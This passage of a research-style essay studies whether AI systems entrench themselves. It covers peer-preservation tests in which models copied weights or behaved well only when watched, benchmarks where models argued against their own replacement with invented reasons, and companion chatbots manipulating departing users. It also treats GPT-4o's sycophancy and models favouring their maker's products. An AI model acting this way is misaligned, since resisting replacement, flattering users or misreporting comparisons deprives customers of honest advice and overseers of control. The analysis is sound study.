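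Comparing weights is the most exact way to tell whether two models are the same, but it is the least useful for a customer who can't see them. After publishing the peer-preservation work, Potter's team ran Gemini 3 Flash again in an unchanged setup and got different results. Google may have altered something behind the same product name, but nobody outside the company can tell. Exactness is also a problem with open weights, since Airbnb's customised Qwen differs from the file Alibaba published but shares most of its history.

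A named character can continue after its weights are completely replaced, as MJ Rathbun apparently did, and the same weights can be given a different character. A model may even favour whatever name its prompt assigns to it. But keeping a name does little to guarantee similar behaviour. Early Claude models often resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's tests, while later ones never did.

Models in a lineage share data, methods and staff, and a tendency can persist from one to the next while its form changes. The replication tested three successive training stages of one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3. The model's combined rate of peer-preserving misconduct stayed between about 15% and 18%, but copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8% while behaving well only when observed rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A developer that had tested only for copied weights would have concluded that training was solving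 the problem. It is hard to know how general this is, because the replication tested a single small model.

Self-entrenchment depends on whether an aim persists, but a shared aim is a poor test of whether two systems are the same one. If the insurer's old and new systems both work to catch fraud, they share that aim because the insurer gave it to both, and nothing has persisted against anyone's wishes. Even an unwanted aim may arise independently in each system. To show that an aim had persisted, the insurer would need evidence of a causal path from the old system to the new one, through weights, notes or training data. It could test for such a path by, for example, running the new system without the old notes and checking whether the behaviour stopped.

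The insurer doesn't have to settle which meaning is correct. Replacing the weights will not help if the trouble came from notes that are kept, and switching to a new brand and starting without the old notes may not help if it came from the weights.

### Why a closed model may be easier to end

Most of these routes depend on open weights, retained notes or further training. A closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, has fewer ways to persist because only its vendor or an authorised host can run it. If the vendor retires it or a government orders its withdrawal, every customer can lose it at once.

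An old version may remain in storage. Kahn notes that Anthropic, in its constitution for Claude, promises to try to preserve the weights of models it no longer offers, even if the company closes. Stored weights have no influence on a former customer, though a developer could later run them again. A closed model would have to get its weights copied to computers outside the vendor's control to escape retirement. In the peer-preservation tests, the weights were on a server that the critic managed. A claims system working through a customer's account normally has no such access to its own weights.

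A firm is much harder to end than a closed model. After the insurer leaves, the firm keeps its staff, its other contracts and its records of the insurer. It can improve its product, hire away the insurer's contacts and return with a better offer in a year. Its formats may tie up old work for even longer, as Oracle's database language did for decades. Ordinary lock-in largely ends when a customer leaves, but the firm that created it can try again, whereas a retired closed model can't.

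The contrast is weaker when only the customer leaves and the vendor keeps running the model for others. The same model might then process the insurer's documents at an outside law firm or answer questions at a repair company the insurer uses. To affect the insurer, it would need permissions and information from those businesses, which it could get through a shared mailbox or project folder.

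## How engagement and retention incentives produce the same pattern

Customers can sometimes persuade a vendor to keep a closed model running for longer than planned. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, paying customers protested and the company quickly brought it back. This outcome would have suited a model that aimed to stay in use, but it didn't require such an aim, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4o partly on users' approval and people will defend a model they are fond of.

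The same doubt applies to the insurer's claims system. If it praises its own work and finds fault with every rival, it may be trying to stay in use, or it may have learned from other people's ratings that users like reassurance.

### From a revenue target to a model's replies

In the commercial explanation, the developer wants people to use its product more and to renew. It may therefore train the model by rewarding replies that users rate highly. When choosing which version to release, it may give different versions to small groups of users (an A/B test) and favor the one they like or use more. It may also instruct the finished model to be warm or to keep a conversation going. Any of these can lead the model to please people, bond with them or discourage them from leaving, so some users stay who would otherwise have left.

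OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training step in which the model writes responses to a prompt and OpenAI scores them on several signals, then updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves.

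A modest change in those weights can alter what a model tells a customer about leaving. Suppose a manager at the insurer asks the claims system whether a rival is worth testing. A frank "yes" might score 0.9 for quality but only 0.5 for approval, because it means extra work. A reassuring answer that the current system is doing well might score 0.7 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If approval has weight *w* and quality has weight 1 − *w*, training favours the reassuring answer when:

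0.7(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* > 0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*

The reassuring answer scores higher once the weight *w* exceeds one third. At a weight of 0.2, the frank answer scores 0.82 and the reassuring one 0.74. At 0.4, the frank answer scores 0.74 and the reassuring one 0.78. The formula has no term for switching vendors, but a developer who raised the weight just to make its model more pleasant could still end up with one that talks customers out of looking elsewhere.

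Self-entrenchment would reach the same answer by another path, which the table sets beside the commercial one.

| | Engagement incentive | The system's own aim |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A developer wants more use and more renewals | Training leaves the system with an aim nobody asked for |
| What produces the behaviour | Ratings, product tests or instructions favour replies that please people | The system works out that its removal would hinder the aim |
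| What the customer sees | Praise, friendliness, doubts about rivals | Praise, friendliness, doubts about rivals |
| Result | The customer stays | The customer stays |

Pleasing people is one of the best ways to stay in use, so a system that has only learned to please can look like one that is trying to entrench itself. The two should behave differently when a manager has clearly decided to leave. The system that has only learned to please would then help with the migration plan, because that is what the manager wants.

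Developers can also be responsible for such behaviour to different degrees. A developer may have ordered it, for example by instructing a companion chatbot to object when people say goodbye. It may have rewarded it without noticing, as can happen when users give flattering replies a thumbs-up. Or it may have noticed the behaviour and left it in place because the usage figures looked good. Esben Kran, who researches manipulative chatbots, makes a similar distinction. VentureBeat's *Darkness rising* reports his concern that the pursuit of profit and engagement may lead developers to "introduce or tolerate" such behaviour.

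Only an order clearly shows that the firm intended to keep people from leaving. A firm that tolerates the behaviour may have the same intent, if it did nothing because it wanted to retain users. A firm that never noticed the effect can't have intended it.

### What companion apps say when a user leaves

The most direct evidence that chatbots discourage users from leaving comes from apps that offer an AI friend or partner. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six of the most downloaded. They had GPT-4o play a user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and examined the reply. They did this 200 times per app, each time with a new account or a fresh conversation, so that no chatbot could draw on an earlier relationship.

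In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The most common type suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the chatbot would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so the average across all six would be about 31%.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Shows advertising | Sells paid extras |
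|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

Flourish fits the commercial explanation well. It is a mental health app from a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as a commercial one. The researchers predicted before the test that it would not manipulate users. But Flourish is a single app, and revenue doesn't explain the order of the other five. Chai shows advertising and sells extras, yet its rate was less than half that of Replika, which has no advertising.

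Some of the replies may also come from the users who wrote the characters, rather than from the developer or the model. Character.ai advertises millions of user-created characters, and the researchers picked popular characters at random there and on PolyBuzz and Talkie. If a user writes a character as a jealous lover, it will object to a goodbye. The app might still contribute by promoting whichever characters hold people's attention. De Freitas and colleagues say it is unclear whether the behaviour comes from optimising the model, from developers' prompts or from side effects of fine-tuning, and whether the designers know how common it is.

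The goal of staying in use doesn't seem to explain this behavior well, because ending a conversation doesn't remove the system. A chatbot that tells a stranger "I exist solely for you" after four exchanges is also following some kind of script, regardless of who wrote it.

The tactics prolong conversations. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a bot built on GPT-4, say goodbye, and receive either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. After a neutral reply, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. When the bot tried to make them curious by saying "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60. With the other four tactics, they sent between 0.93 and 1.59. Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment, explained the extra engagement. Of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative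 reply, about three quarters repeated that they meant to leave. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the curiosity tactic worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

However, the experiments measured how much longer people stayed in one sitting, up to a limit of ten minutes, and not whether they came back the next day or renewed a subscription, which is what matters for lock-in. A few extra minutes are valuable to an app that sells advertising, but they don't give a business customer a reason to renew a contract.

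### Friendliness and brand bias in general-purpose models

Companies that sell companionship have an unusually strong reason to encourage attachment. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar behavior in general-purpose models. It used 660 prompts to test 14 models from five companies for dark patterns, meaning design that steers people against their own intentions, usually for profit. Three of the tested models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, also judged the replies, so each judge scored some of its own answers.

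On average, the models showed "user retention" in 77% of the relevant replies and "brand bias" in 29%. User retention means trying to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. In one example, a user asks whether the model could talk every day, and it answers that it would be delighted. Brand bias means making the developer's own products look better, as when a Meta model discusses only Llama when asked about the best chatbots.

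These percentages don't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the prompts to provoke it. The retention prompts also tested friendliness, which is quite different from discouraging a customer who wants to leave. And the experiment examined only what the models wrote, so it can't show that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products", as the paper's abstract says.

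The results across models only partly support the commercial explanation. If developers were training models to increase sales, retention and brand bias scores should tend to rise together. Mistral 7B scored 93% on retention and 1% on brand bias, while GPT-4 scored 65% and 64%. Llama 3 70B had the highest retention score, 97%, although anyone can download and run it without paying Meta. Kran and colleagues found that models from the same company had similar rates, and suggest that these may reflect the company's values and policies. Shared data and training methods could also explain the similarity.

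Newer models scored about as high. *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly 40 models, most from 2025, with 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. User retention was again among the highest-scoring categories, at 72.4% in Chinese and 75.2% in English. The table gives the English results for seven models.

| Model | User retention | Brand bias | Weights open to download |
|---|---|---|---|
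| Qwen3-235B (without reasoning) | 96% | 32% | Yes |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 91% | 18% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 19% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 19% | No |
| o3 | 59% | 14% | No |
| Claude Opus 4 (with reasoning) | 41% | 1% | No |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 3% | No |

GPT-4o, which became famous for its users' attachment to it, had one of the lowest retention scores. In the original DarkBench, it scored 84% on retention and 63% on brand bias, compared with 3% on brand bias in the later benchmark. The teams used different prompts and partly different judges, and may have tested different versions of the model, so it's hard to say which scores are more accurate. Both benchmarks score a single reply to a single prompt, so they wouldn't detect an attachment that grew over months of conversation.

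Liu and colleagues also added a category closer to the insurer's problem, "asymmetry abuse", which covers replies that exploit a user's admitted lack of knowledge, for example by recommending whatever benefits the developer or a third party. It appeared in 17.8% of replies. An insurer whose staff no longer understand the claims process would be asking questions with the same lack of knowledge. An agent that chooses its maker's products while it works could deepen the insurer's dependence even if no one asked for a recommendation.

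### GPT-4o from April 2025 to its retirement

GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a model that people fought to keep. OpenAI released it in May 2024 and updated its personality several times. An update rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, and according to OpenAI it also fuelled anger, confirmed doubts and urged impulsive actions.

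The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially judged that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. Raising *w* in the insurer's example has the same effect. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its community forum, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

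Some expert testers had also told OpenAI before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the model, so it released it. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the release had been a mistake. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

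OpenAI seems to have rewarded most of this behaviour without noticing it. The testers did raise doubts, and OpenAI overrode them because users liked the update, which is slight evidence that it noticed the behaviour and left it in place. But if OpenAI had wanted flattery in order to retain users, it probably would not have withdrawn the update within days and published an account of its errors.

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed course within 24 hours because of overwhelming requests from paying customers. The model returned only for subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). The April update to GPT-4o had been withdrawn after only a few days, so it wasn't the version these customers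 were defending and can't be the main source of their attachment.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o. It said it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13 because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and retiring old models let the company focus on the ones most people used (OpenAI, 2026). ChatGPT had 190 million daily users by one 2025 estimate, so 0.1% could be about 190,000 people. If the company counted all ChatGPT users, the share must have been higher among subscribers, the only people who could choose GPT-4o.

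Three days before GPT-4o's retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were preparing for the loss by building their own versions. They could try to recreate the model's character, but they had no access to its weights. This time, OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

The campaign to save GPT-4o continued anyway. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an October report by a Chinese technology outlet, describes a supporter's proposal that OpenAI publish the weights of its retired models. The supporter did not ask for the training data or methods, and said OpenAI would not have to keep running the model. If OpenAI agreed, GPT-4o would survive in a form that no vendor could withdraw.

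Developers can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. OpenAI plans to shut down the remaining standard versions there on January 14, 2027, though it says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. Attached users delayed GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT by about six months, against the vendor's wishes, which is the outcome a self-entrenching AI would aim for.

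### Did the model recruit its defenders?

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), the writer Adele Lopez says that GPT-4o "inspired a successful campaign" for its own return. Lopez had first put this down to luck but was no longer so sure.

Lopez read through hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts belonging to people who believed they had awakened a conscious persona in a chatbot. Such cases were rare before 2025 and multiplied in April of that year, mostly among users of GPT-4o. The users typically began posting manifestos the persona had written, and often advocated for AI rights. Many also shared "seeds", prompts that bring out similar personas, and "spores", files that allow a particular persona to continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Lopez calls a persona parasitic when it harms its user, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs.

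A parasite need not intend anything, and Lopez thinks the behaviour is probably mostly unplanned. The essay also considers a deliberate version, in which personas build a following and try to stop particular models from being retired. That would be self-entrenchment, and spores would be a way for it to outlast a change of vendor.

The deliberate version has difficulties. A persona that can move to another company's model has less reason to save GPT-4o, and Lopez found that the AI was often the one to suggest moving. The August 2025 protest also began after GPT-4o had disappeared from ChatGPT, so any recruiting must have happened earlier. Lopez had few full transcripts and worked mainly from public posts, which can show that attached users campaigned but not how often GPT-4o had encouraged them to.

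The alternative is that training for approval explains everything. OpenAI rewarded replies that people liked, the model became warm and agreeable, people grew attached to it, and they objected when the company took it away. On this view, the users did all the planning. A commenter on Lopez's essay called such campaigns misguided altruism, which is natural if people believe a chatbot is a sentient being in trouble. Lopez replied that altruism plays a part, but so does a sense of self-importance that the AI encouraged.

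One of Lopez's own observations supports the approval explanation. Most personas promoted mystical ideas, but some rejected them and seemed to mirror their users' views. A system that has learned to please would do this, whereas one pursuing its own cause should have tried to change its users' minds.

Approval doesn't explain, though, why so many personas wrote about the same things, especially spirals and recursion. But this similarity doesn't require the model to have had an aim, because the users were mostly talking to the same model and some were copying the same prompts from one another. When Lopez tried a few of these prompts on GPT-5, about half produced a similar persona.

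*The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the sycophancy of an OpenAI model to the company's decisions rather than to the model itself. It argues that OpenAI knowingly released a sycophantic version, and says that testers came back more often. OpenAI's account confirms that the company released the update despite doubts because testers liked it. The account lists "usage patterns" among the things OpenAI's A/B tests measure, but doesn't say whether return visits rose.

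*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez's essay, points out that talk of parasites had so far been mostly descriptive, and asks what the idea predicts. One useful prediction is that if GPT-4o was recruiting defenders, it would have argued against its retirement even with unattached users who welcomed the change. A model that had only learned to please would have agreed with them. OpenAI could check this in old conversations, but outsiders have only the transcripts that users chose to publish, mostly from people who were attached to the model. On the present evidence, training for approval is the better explanation, because OpenAI has itself described that mechanism and nobody has shown that the model planned anything.

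### When commercial training works against the vendor

Even if GPT-4o had no aim of its own, its training made users loyal to that one model. OpenAI did not want this, because a vendor benefits when customers are loyal to the company. In Klemperer's terms, these users had made an investment specific to GPT-4o, and they would lose it by moving to GPT-5 just as they would by moving to a rival. The upgrade therefore gave them a reason to reconsider their subscription.

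OpenAI responded by trying to transfer users' attachment to newer models. It says feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with changes to their personality and new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. By then the company knew that people had become attached to a warm model, so it chose warmth deliberately, although giving users what they ask for is also ordinary product design. Users who become attached to a newer model may soon lose that one too. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o.

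Companion apps can also drive users away by trying to keep them talking. In their last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a user's goodbye and a chatbot's reply, then asked how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 when the chatbot begged the user not to leave, and 74 when it described grabbing the user's arm. A developer that rewarded its model for longer conversations could therefore lose subscribers, and its usage figures would look good until they left. But the curiosity tactic, which had prolonged conversations the most, produced an average of 43, about the same as the neutral reply. Commercial pressure would tend to favour this tactic, since it prolongs conversations and people don't seem to resent it.

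Commercial training could also, in principle, produce a real aim. A system rewarded for approval across many tasks might begin to plan how to get approval, rather than just repeat behavior that training had reinforced. Being replaced would end that approval, so the system might resist an upgrade that the developer wanted. The developer would have supplied the original reward but would no longer control what the system did to obtain it. There is no good evidence that GPT-4o reached this point.

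Lopez also suggests that because the campaign to save GPT-4o is now part of the public text on which developers train their models, "future models will know it works". A later model that aimed to stay in use would not have to discover the tactic. But knowing about a tactic doesn't give a model a reason to use it, and the same text also records that OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o.

### What developers promise, and what outsiders can check

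Developers have policies against this kind of dependence. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should not flatter people or encourage them to use or rely on it more than is good for them. The document accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for working code may not want to learn to write it.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released its sycophantic April 2025 update to GPT‑4o. A written rule is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over problems with a model's personality or honesty, even if A/B tests looked good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it would also change its training methods and instructions to steer the model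 away from flattery. OpenAI was studying emotional reliance at the time too, but had not made this part of its release process.

Outsiders can check some of the results. Claude models had some of the lowest user retention scores in DarkBench+, which fits Anthropic's stated policy. But they still failed 41% to 50% of the English retention prompts, and Claude models scored between 41% and 84% in the original DarkBench. Neither study tested a model released after the constitution. The benchmarks also count friendliness as a failure when it suggests a personal relationship, whereas a developer may consider some warmth good for people. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a developer broke its promise, because the developer's definition of harmful reliance may differ from the benchmark's.

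The causes are much harder to check than the results. Kran and colleagues could not systematically test finished chat products, because developers keep those products' instructions private. If a model behaves well in a benchmark but discourages users from leaving an app, the app's instructions may be responsible, and customers usually can't read them. Developers also keep the weights of the different rewards private. OpenAI said that thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed to the April failure, but not how much weight they had carried.

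The most useful evidence would come from training one version of a model with the approval reward and one without it, then counting how many users of each were still using it months later. A developer that already runs A/B tests could do this. OpenAI's account of the April update doesn't include such a comparison, and the update lasted only a few days, which was too short to collect the data.

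## Experiments on whether a model favours itself or its maker

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model without its approval reward, but they can change what it reads. If they hold the facts of a decision fixed and vary only who stands to gain, a consistent change in the answers shows that the model leans towards one party. For example, the insurer could ask its claims system to compare two unnamed products, then ask again after revealing that one of them is the claims system itself.

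### The same upgrade from both sides

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, built a benchmark on this principle and ran it on 23 models, most of them from 2025. Each of the 1,000 scenarios describes two systems by their scores on three to five standard tests. A company already uses one system and is considering replacing it with the other, which scores up to five percentage points higher on average. The model judges each scenario twice with the same scores, once as the deployed system and once as the candidate to replace it.

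A model is consistent if it recommends the upgrade in both roles, or recommends keeping the old system in both. It shows self-preservation bias if it argues for keeping the old system when it is the old system, and for installing the new one when it is the new one. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which this happens:

self-preservation rate = *n*/*N*

Here *N* is the number of scenarios, and *n* is the number in which the model answers "keep" when it is the deployed system and "replace" when it is the candidate. A model that judged only by the scores would have a rate of zero, however large an improvement it required before recommending a change. Random answers would give a rate of about 25%.

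| Model | Released | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast (without reasoning) | September 2025 | 77.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | July 2024 | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | December 2025 | 61.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 51.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | November 2025 | 20.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 3.5% |

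Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40%. Random answers can't explain this, because they would produce as many reversals against a model's role as in favour of it. Grok 4 Fast favoured its own role in 77.0% of scenarios and never went against it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 came out a month apart and had very different rates, so a developer's general policy doesn't seem to determine a model's rate.

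The reversals were concentrated in the roughly half of scenarios where the new system was less than two points better. In one example, a model in the deployed role wrote that its rival scored higher on all four tests. It then planned to "mention stability, interpretability, and integration costs to argue for retention", although the prompt contained none of these. Migliarini and colleagues call such costs fabricated, which is a little harsh, since switching costs are real and most companies in VentureBeat's survey had paid them. The better evidence of bias is that models dismissed the same costs when placed in the candidate role.

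As a control, the researchers asked some of the models to compare the two systems as an outside adviser with no stake. The candidate's verdicts agreed with the adviser's more often than chance in all six models they report. The deployed system's verdicts agreed less often than chance in three of them and barely more often in two others. The bias therefore comes mainly from the deployed system's resistance. This is less clear at small margins, at least for gpt-oss-20b, where the adviser mostly sided with the deployed system, so the candidate overstated its case.

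None of these models was really facing replacement. Each had read an invented job description and may have argued for its side only because the role called for it. The large effects of changing the instructions fit this explanation. Telling Qwen3-30B-Instruct to accept replacement lowered its rate from 76.6% to 32.1%, and the same instruction lowered the rate for the version that reasons before answering from 33.2% to 3.2%. However, the bias also appeared when the scenario described the deployed system as a security risk that produced more malicious code than its rival. An adviser that defends its position under those conditions is dangerous even if it is only playing a role.

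The breakdown suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low self-preservation rate isn't a sign of impartiality. The model went against its assigned role in 23.7% of scenarios, while the other five models in the breakdown did so in at most 1%. It was consistent in 72.6%, not much better than the 65.8% of Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which had a far higher self-preservation rate. In a further test with real product names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any challenger, in 51% to 100% of trials. The challengers included GPT-5, which had a lower listed score on a test of graduate-level science. Migliarini and colleagues warn that the model may be excessively deferential, perhaps because its safety training over-corrected. The insurer couldn't rely on such a model's advice either, because it would recommend a worse product as readily as a better one.

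### Accepting a successor but refusing a rival

In the test with real names, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 favoured newer models from their own makers over outside models. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, in 89% of trials, but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, even though Claude's scores were higher than its own. GPT-5.1 accepted GPT-5.2 in 68% of trials and resisted outside models, citing reasons such as "ecosystem compatibility".

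A system trying to keep its present model in use should have resisted both replacements. The vendor would want Gemini to accept the developer's upgrade and refuse the rival, and training could have taught it to favour Google's products. But Gemini might also treat its successor as a continuation of itself, in which case accepting the upgrade would serve its own aim, much as Salib suggested. A third possibility is that Gemini was applying ordinary product knowledge, since moving within one product family is often easier and a consultant with no loyalty to Google might say so. The two challengers also had different scores, so some of the gap may reflect how good each one looked.

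Migliarini and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because changing the successor's name changed all of them together. They also described an invented candidate as a fine-tuned version of the deployed model. This lowered the self-preservation rate by 8.7 points for Qwen3-30B-Instruct and by 16.5 for the reasoning version, though the reasoning version's rate already varied by about 15 points between runs. Calling the candidate a competitor raised both rates by about five points. Migliarini and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that models identify with their successors. But a fine-tuned version of the same model would also be easier to install, so the description changes the practical case for upgrading as well as the sense of identity.

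Researchers could run a cleaner experiment by telling Gemini that both moves cost the same and giving the two challengers identical scores. If Gemini still preferred Google's challenger, product knowledge would be a much weaker explanation. They could then attach Google's name to the rival and see whether Gemini preferred that one instead.

### A preference that follows the name

Researchers have already given models false names, though with different questions. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries on eight models. In the basic task, a model reads a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and writes one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word. A model shows a preference for itself if it pairs its own name with the pleasant words and its rival's name with the unpleasant ones.

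GPT-4o, released in 2024, showed this preference almost always in the ChatGPT web app, but not through OpenAI's API, the connection that programs use. The web app's instructions identify the model as ChatGPT, while the API included no such line. The researchers added one, then replaced it with a line that gave the model a false identity.

| Identity in GPT-4o's instructions | Word pairings favouring GPT over Gemini | Word pairings favouring OpenAI over Google |
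|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (web app) | 98.4% | Not tested |
| None (API) | 52.7% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT (API) | 94.3% | 97.9% |
| Gemini (API) | 0.2% | 10.0% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash, from early 2025, followed its assigned name less completely. When its instructions called it ChatGPT, its preference for Gemini over GPT fell from 98.9% to 55.6%. When they called it Claude, its preference for Gemini over Claude reversed. The effect also appeared with Kingo, an invented model that neither system could have learned about in training, and extended to Kingo's fictional maker.

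The effect on practical judgements was much smaller. The two models rated job applicants who had praised a particular AI product, security software built on one of these products, and a hospital chatbot. They favoured the option connected with their assigned name in 20 of 24 comparisons, usually by less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o rated the chatbot's safety at 4.77 when GPT powered it and 4.61 when Gemini did. When told it was Gemini, it rated the GPT version at 4.57 and the Gemini version at 5.12. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased made little difference overall. Lehr works for Cangrade, which sells hiring software and so has some commercial interest in how well AI systems judge applicants.

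These models' loyalty seems to depend on the name they are given rather than on their weights or the company that trained them. GPT-4o favoured Google after being told in one sentence that it was Gemini. A vendor training for brand loyalty would hardly want that, and a system protecting its own weights would gain nothing from it. If a reseller sold the insurer the same model under the name "ClaimsMate", the model might start favouring ClaimsMate, which would benefit the reseller.

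Lehr and colleagues reject role-play as the explanation because the models stayed biased when told to be neutral. That instruction may have been too weak to override a role that the same prompt had set up. Their better evidence is that both models paired pleasant words with "me" even without an assigned name. But people mostly write favourably about themselves, so a model could learn this association from ordinary text without any plan to act on it.

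### Newer models and their makers

Some newer models favour their maker without being told who it is. In *LLMs Play Favorites*, Pinkowish gave a purchasing agent four proposals that were identical except for the vendor's name. The agent ran in turn on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.4 mini, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both OpenAI models chose OpenAI unusually often even when the prompt didn't identify it as their maker, and telling a model who made it also changed which vendor it recommended. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first or last vendor in 70% of runs, when an even spread would give 50%, so unless the order is rotated, a preference for a position in the list could easily look like a preference for a vendor.

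A familiar name also wins most easily when the offers are otherwise identical. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three models to recommend one of ten skincare products with the same price, ratings and ingredients. Nine of the brands were fictional. The real brand won all 670 trials, although no model's interests were at stake. But a fictional brand won about half the time once its rating was only 0.075 stars higher. OpenAI is a very familiar name, so familiarity could explain part of its success with its own models.

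Comparing several developers' models on the same question helps separate familiarity from favouritism. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) compared 102 models between September 30 and October 10, 2026. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other developers' models. Yet Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome browser less often than other developers' models did. Search is Google's main business, so training for the company's commercial benefit explains the whole pattern poorly, and an association with the model's own name explains it better.

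Parikh also traced how recommendations changed during the training of three open models. The largest shifts, of 11 to 24 points, came at the stage where a model learns which of two answers is better. Only three of the 260,000 answer pairs used to train one model had a favoured answer that named the brand models now tend to pick. Another model was trained on GPT-4o's ratings, and its recommendations shifted towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends. A developer can therefore change what its model recommends without including product comparisons in the training data, and perhaps without noticing. This analysis covered consumer brands, so it is still unknown whether loyalty to an AI developer spreads in the same way.

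The bias can also affect advice that isn't about products. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to pop and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. It often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely stated that its estimate was biased. GPT models showed no bias on this question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the tests are more likely to find biases in Claude than in other models.

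Other tests rank the companies differently. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, compared models' rankings of AI products with benchmark results. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google placed their own company's products 0.2 positions too high on average, and OpenAI's models were the most self-promoting. DarkBench's brand-bias scores also changed greatly between versions of that test. None of these studies is enough on its own to show that a particular developer's models are impartial.

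Some apparent self-preference is a taste for model-written text that models share. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed experiments in which models chose between product descriptions and other texts. All five models picked GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. Any extra preference for a model's own writing was too small to detect. The author runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business.

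### Coding agents that choose their maker's products

A manager can disagree with a biased recommendation, but a coding agent may make the same choice in a program that nobody reads. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* reports experiments on Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in OpenAI's Codex, both from February 2026. The agents had to add an AI feature to a program, which meant choosing a software development kit, the code library a program uses to call a company's models. Claude chose Anthropic's kit more than 80% of the time, and Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time.

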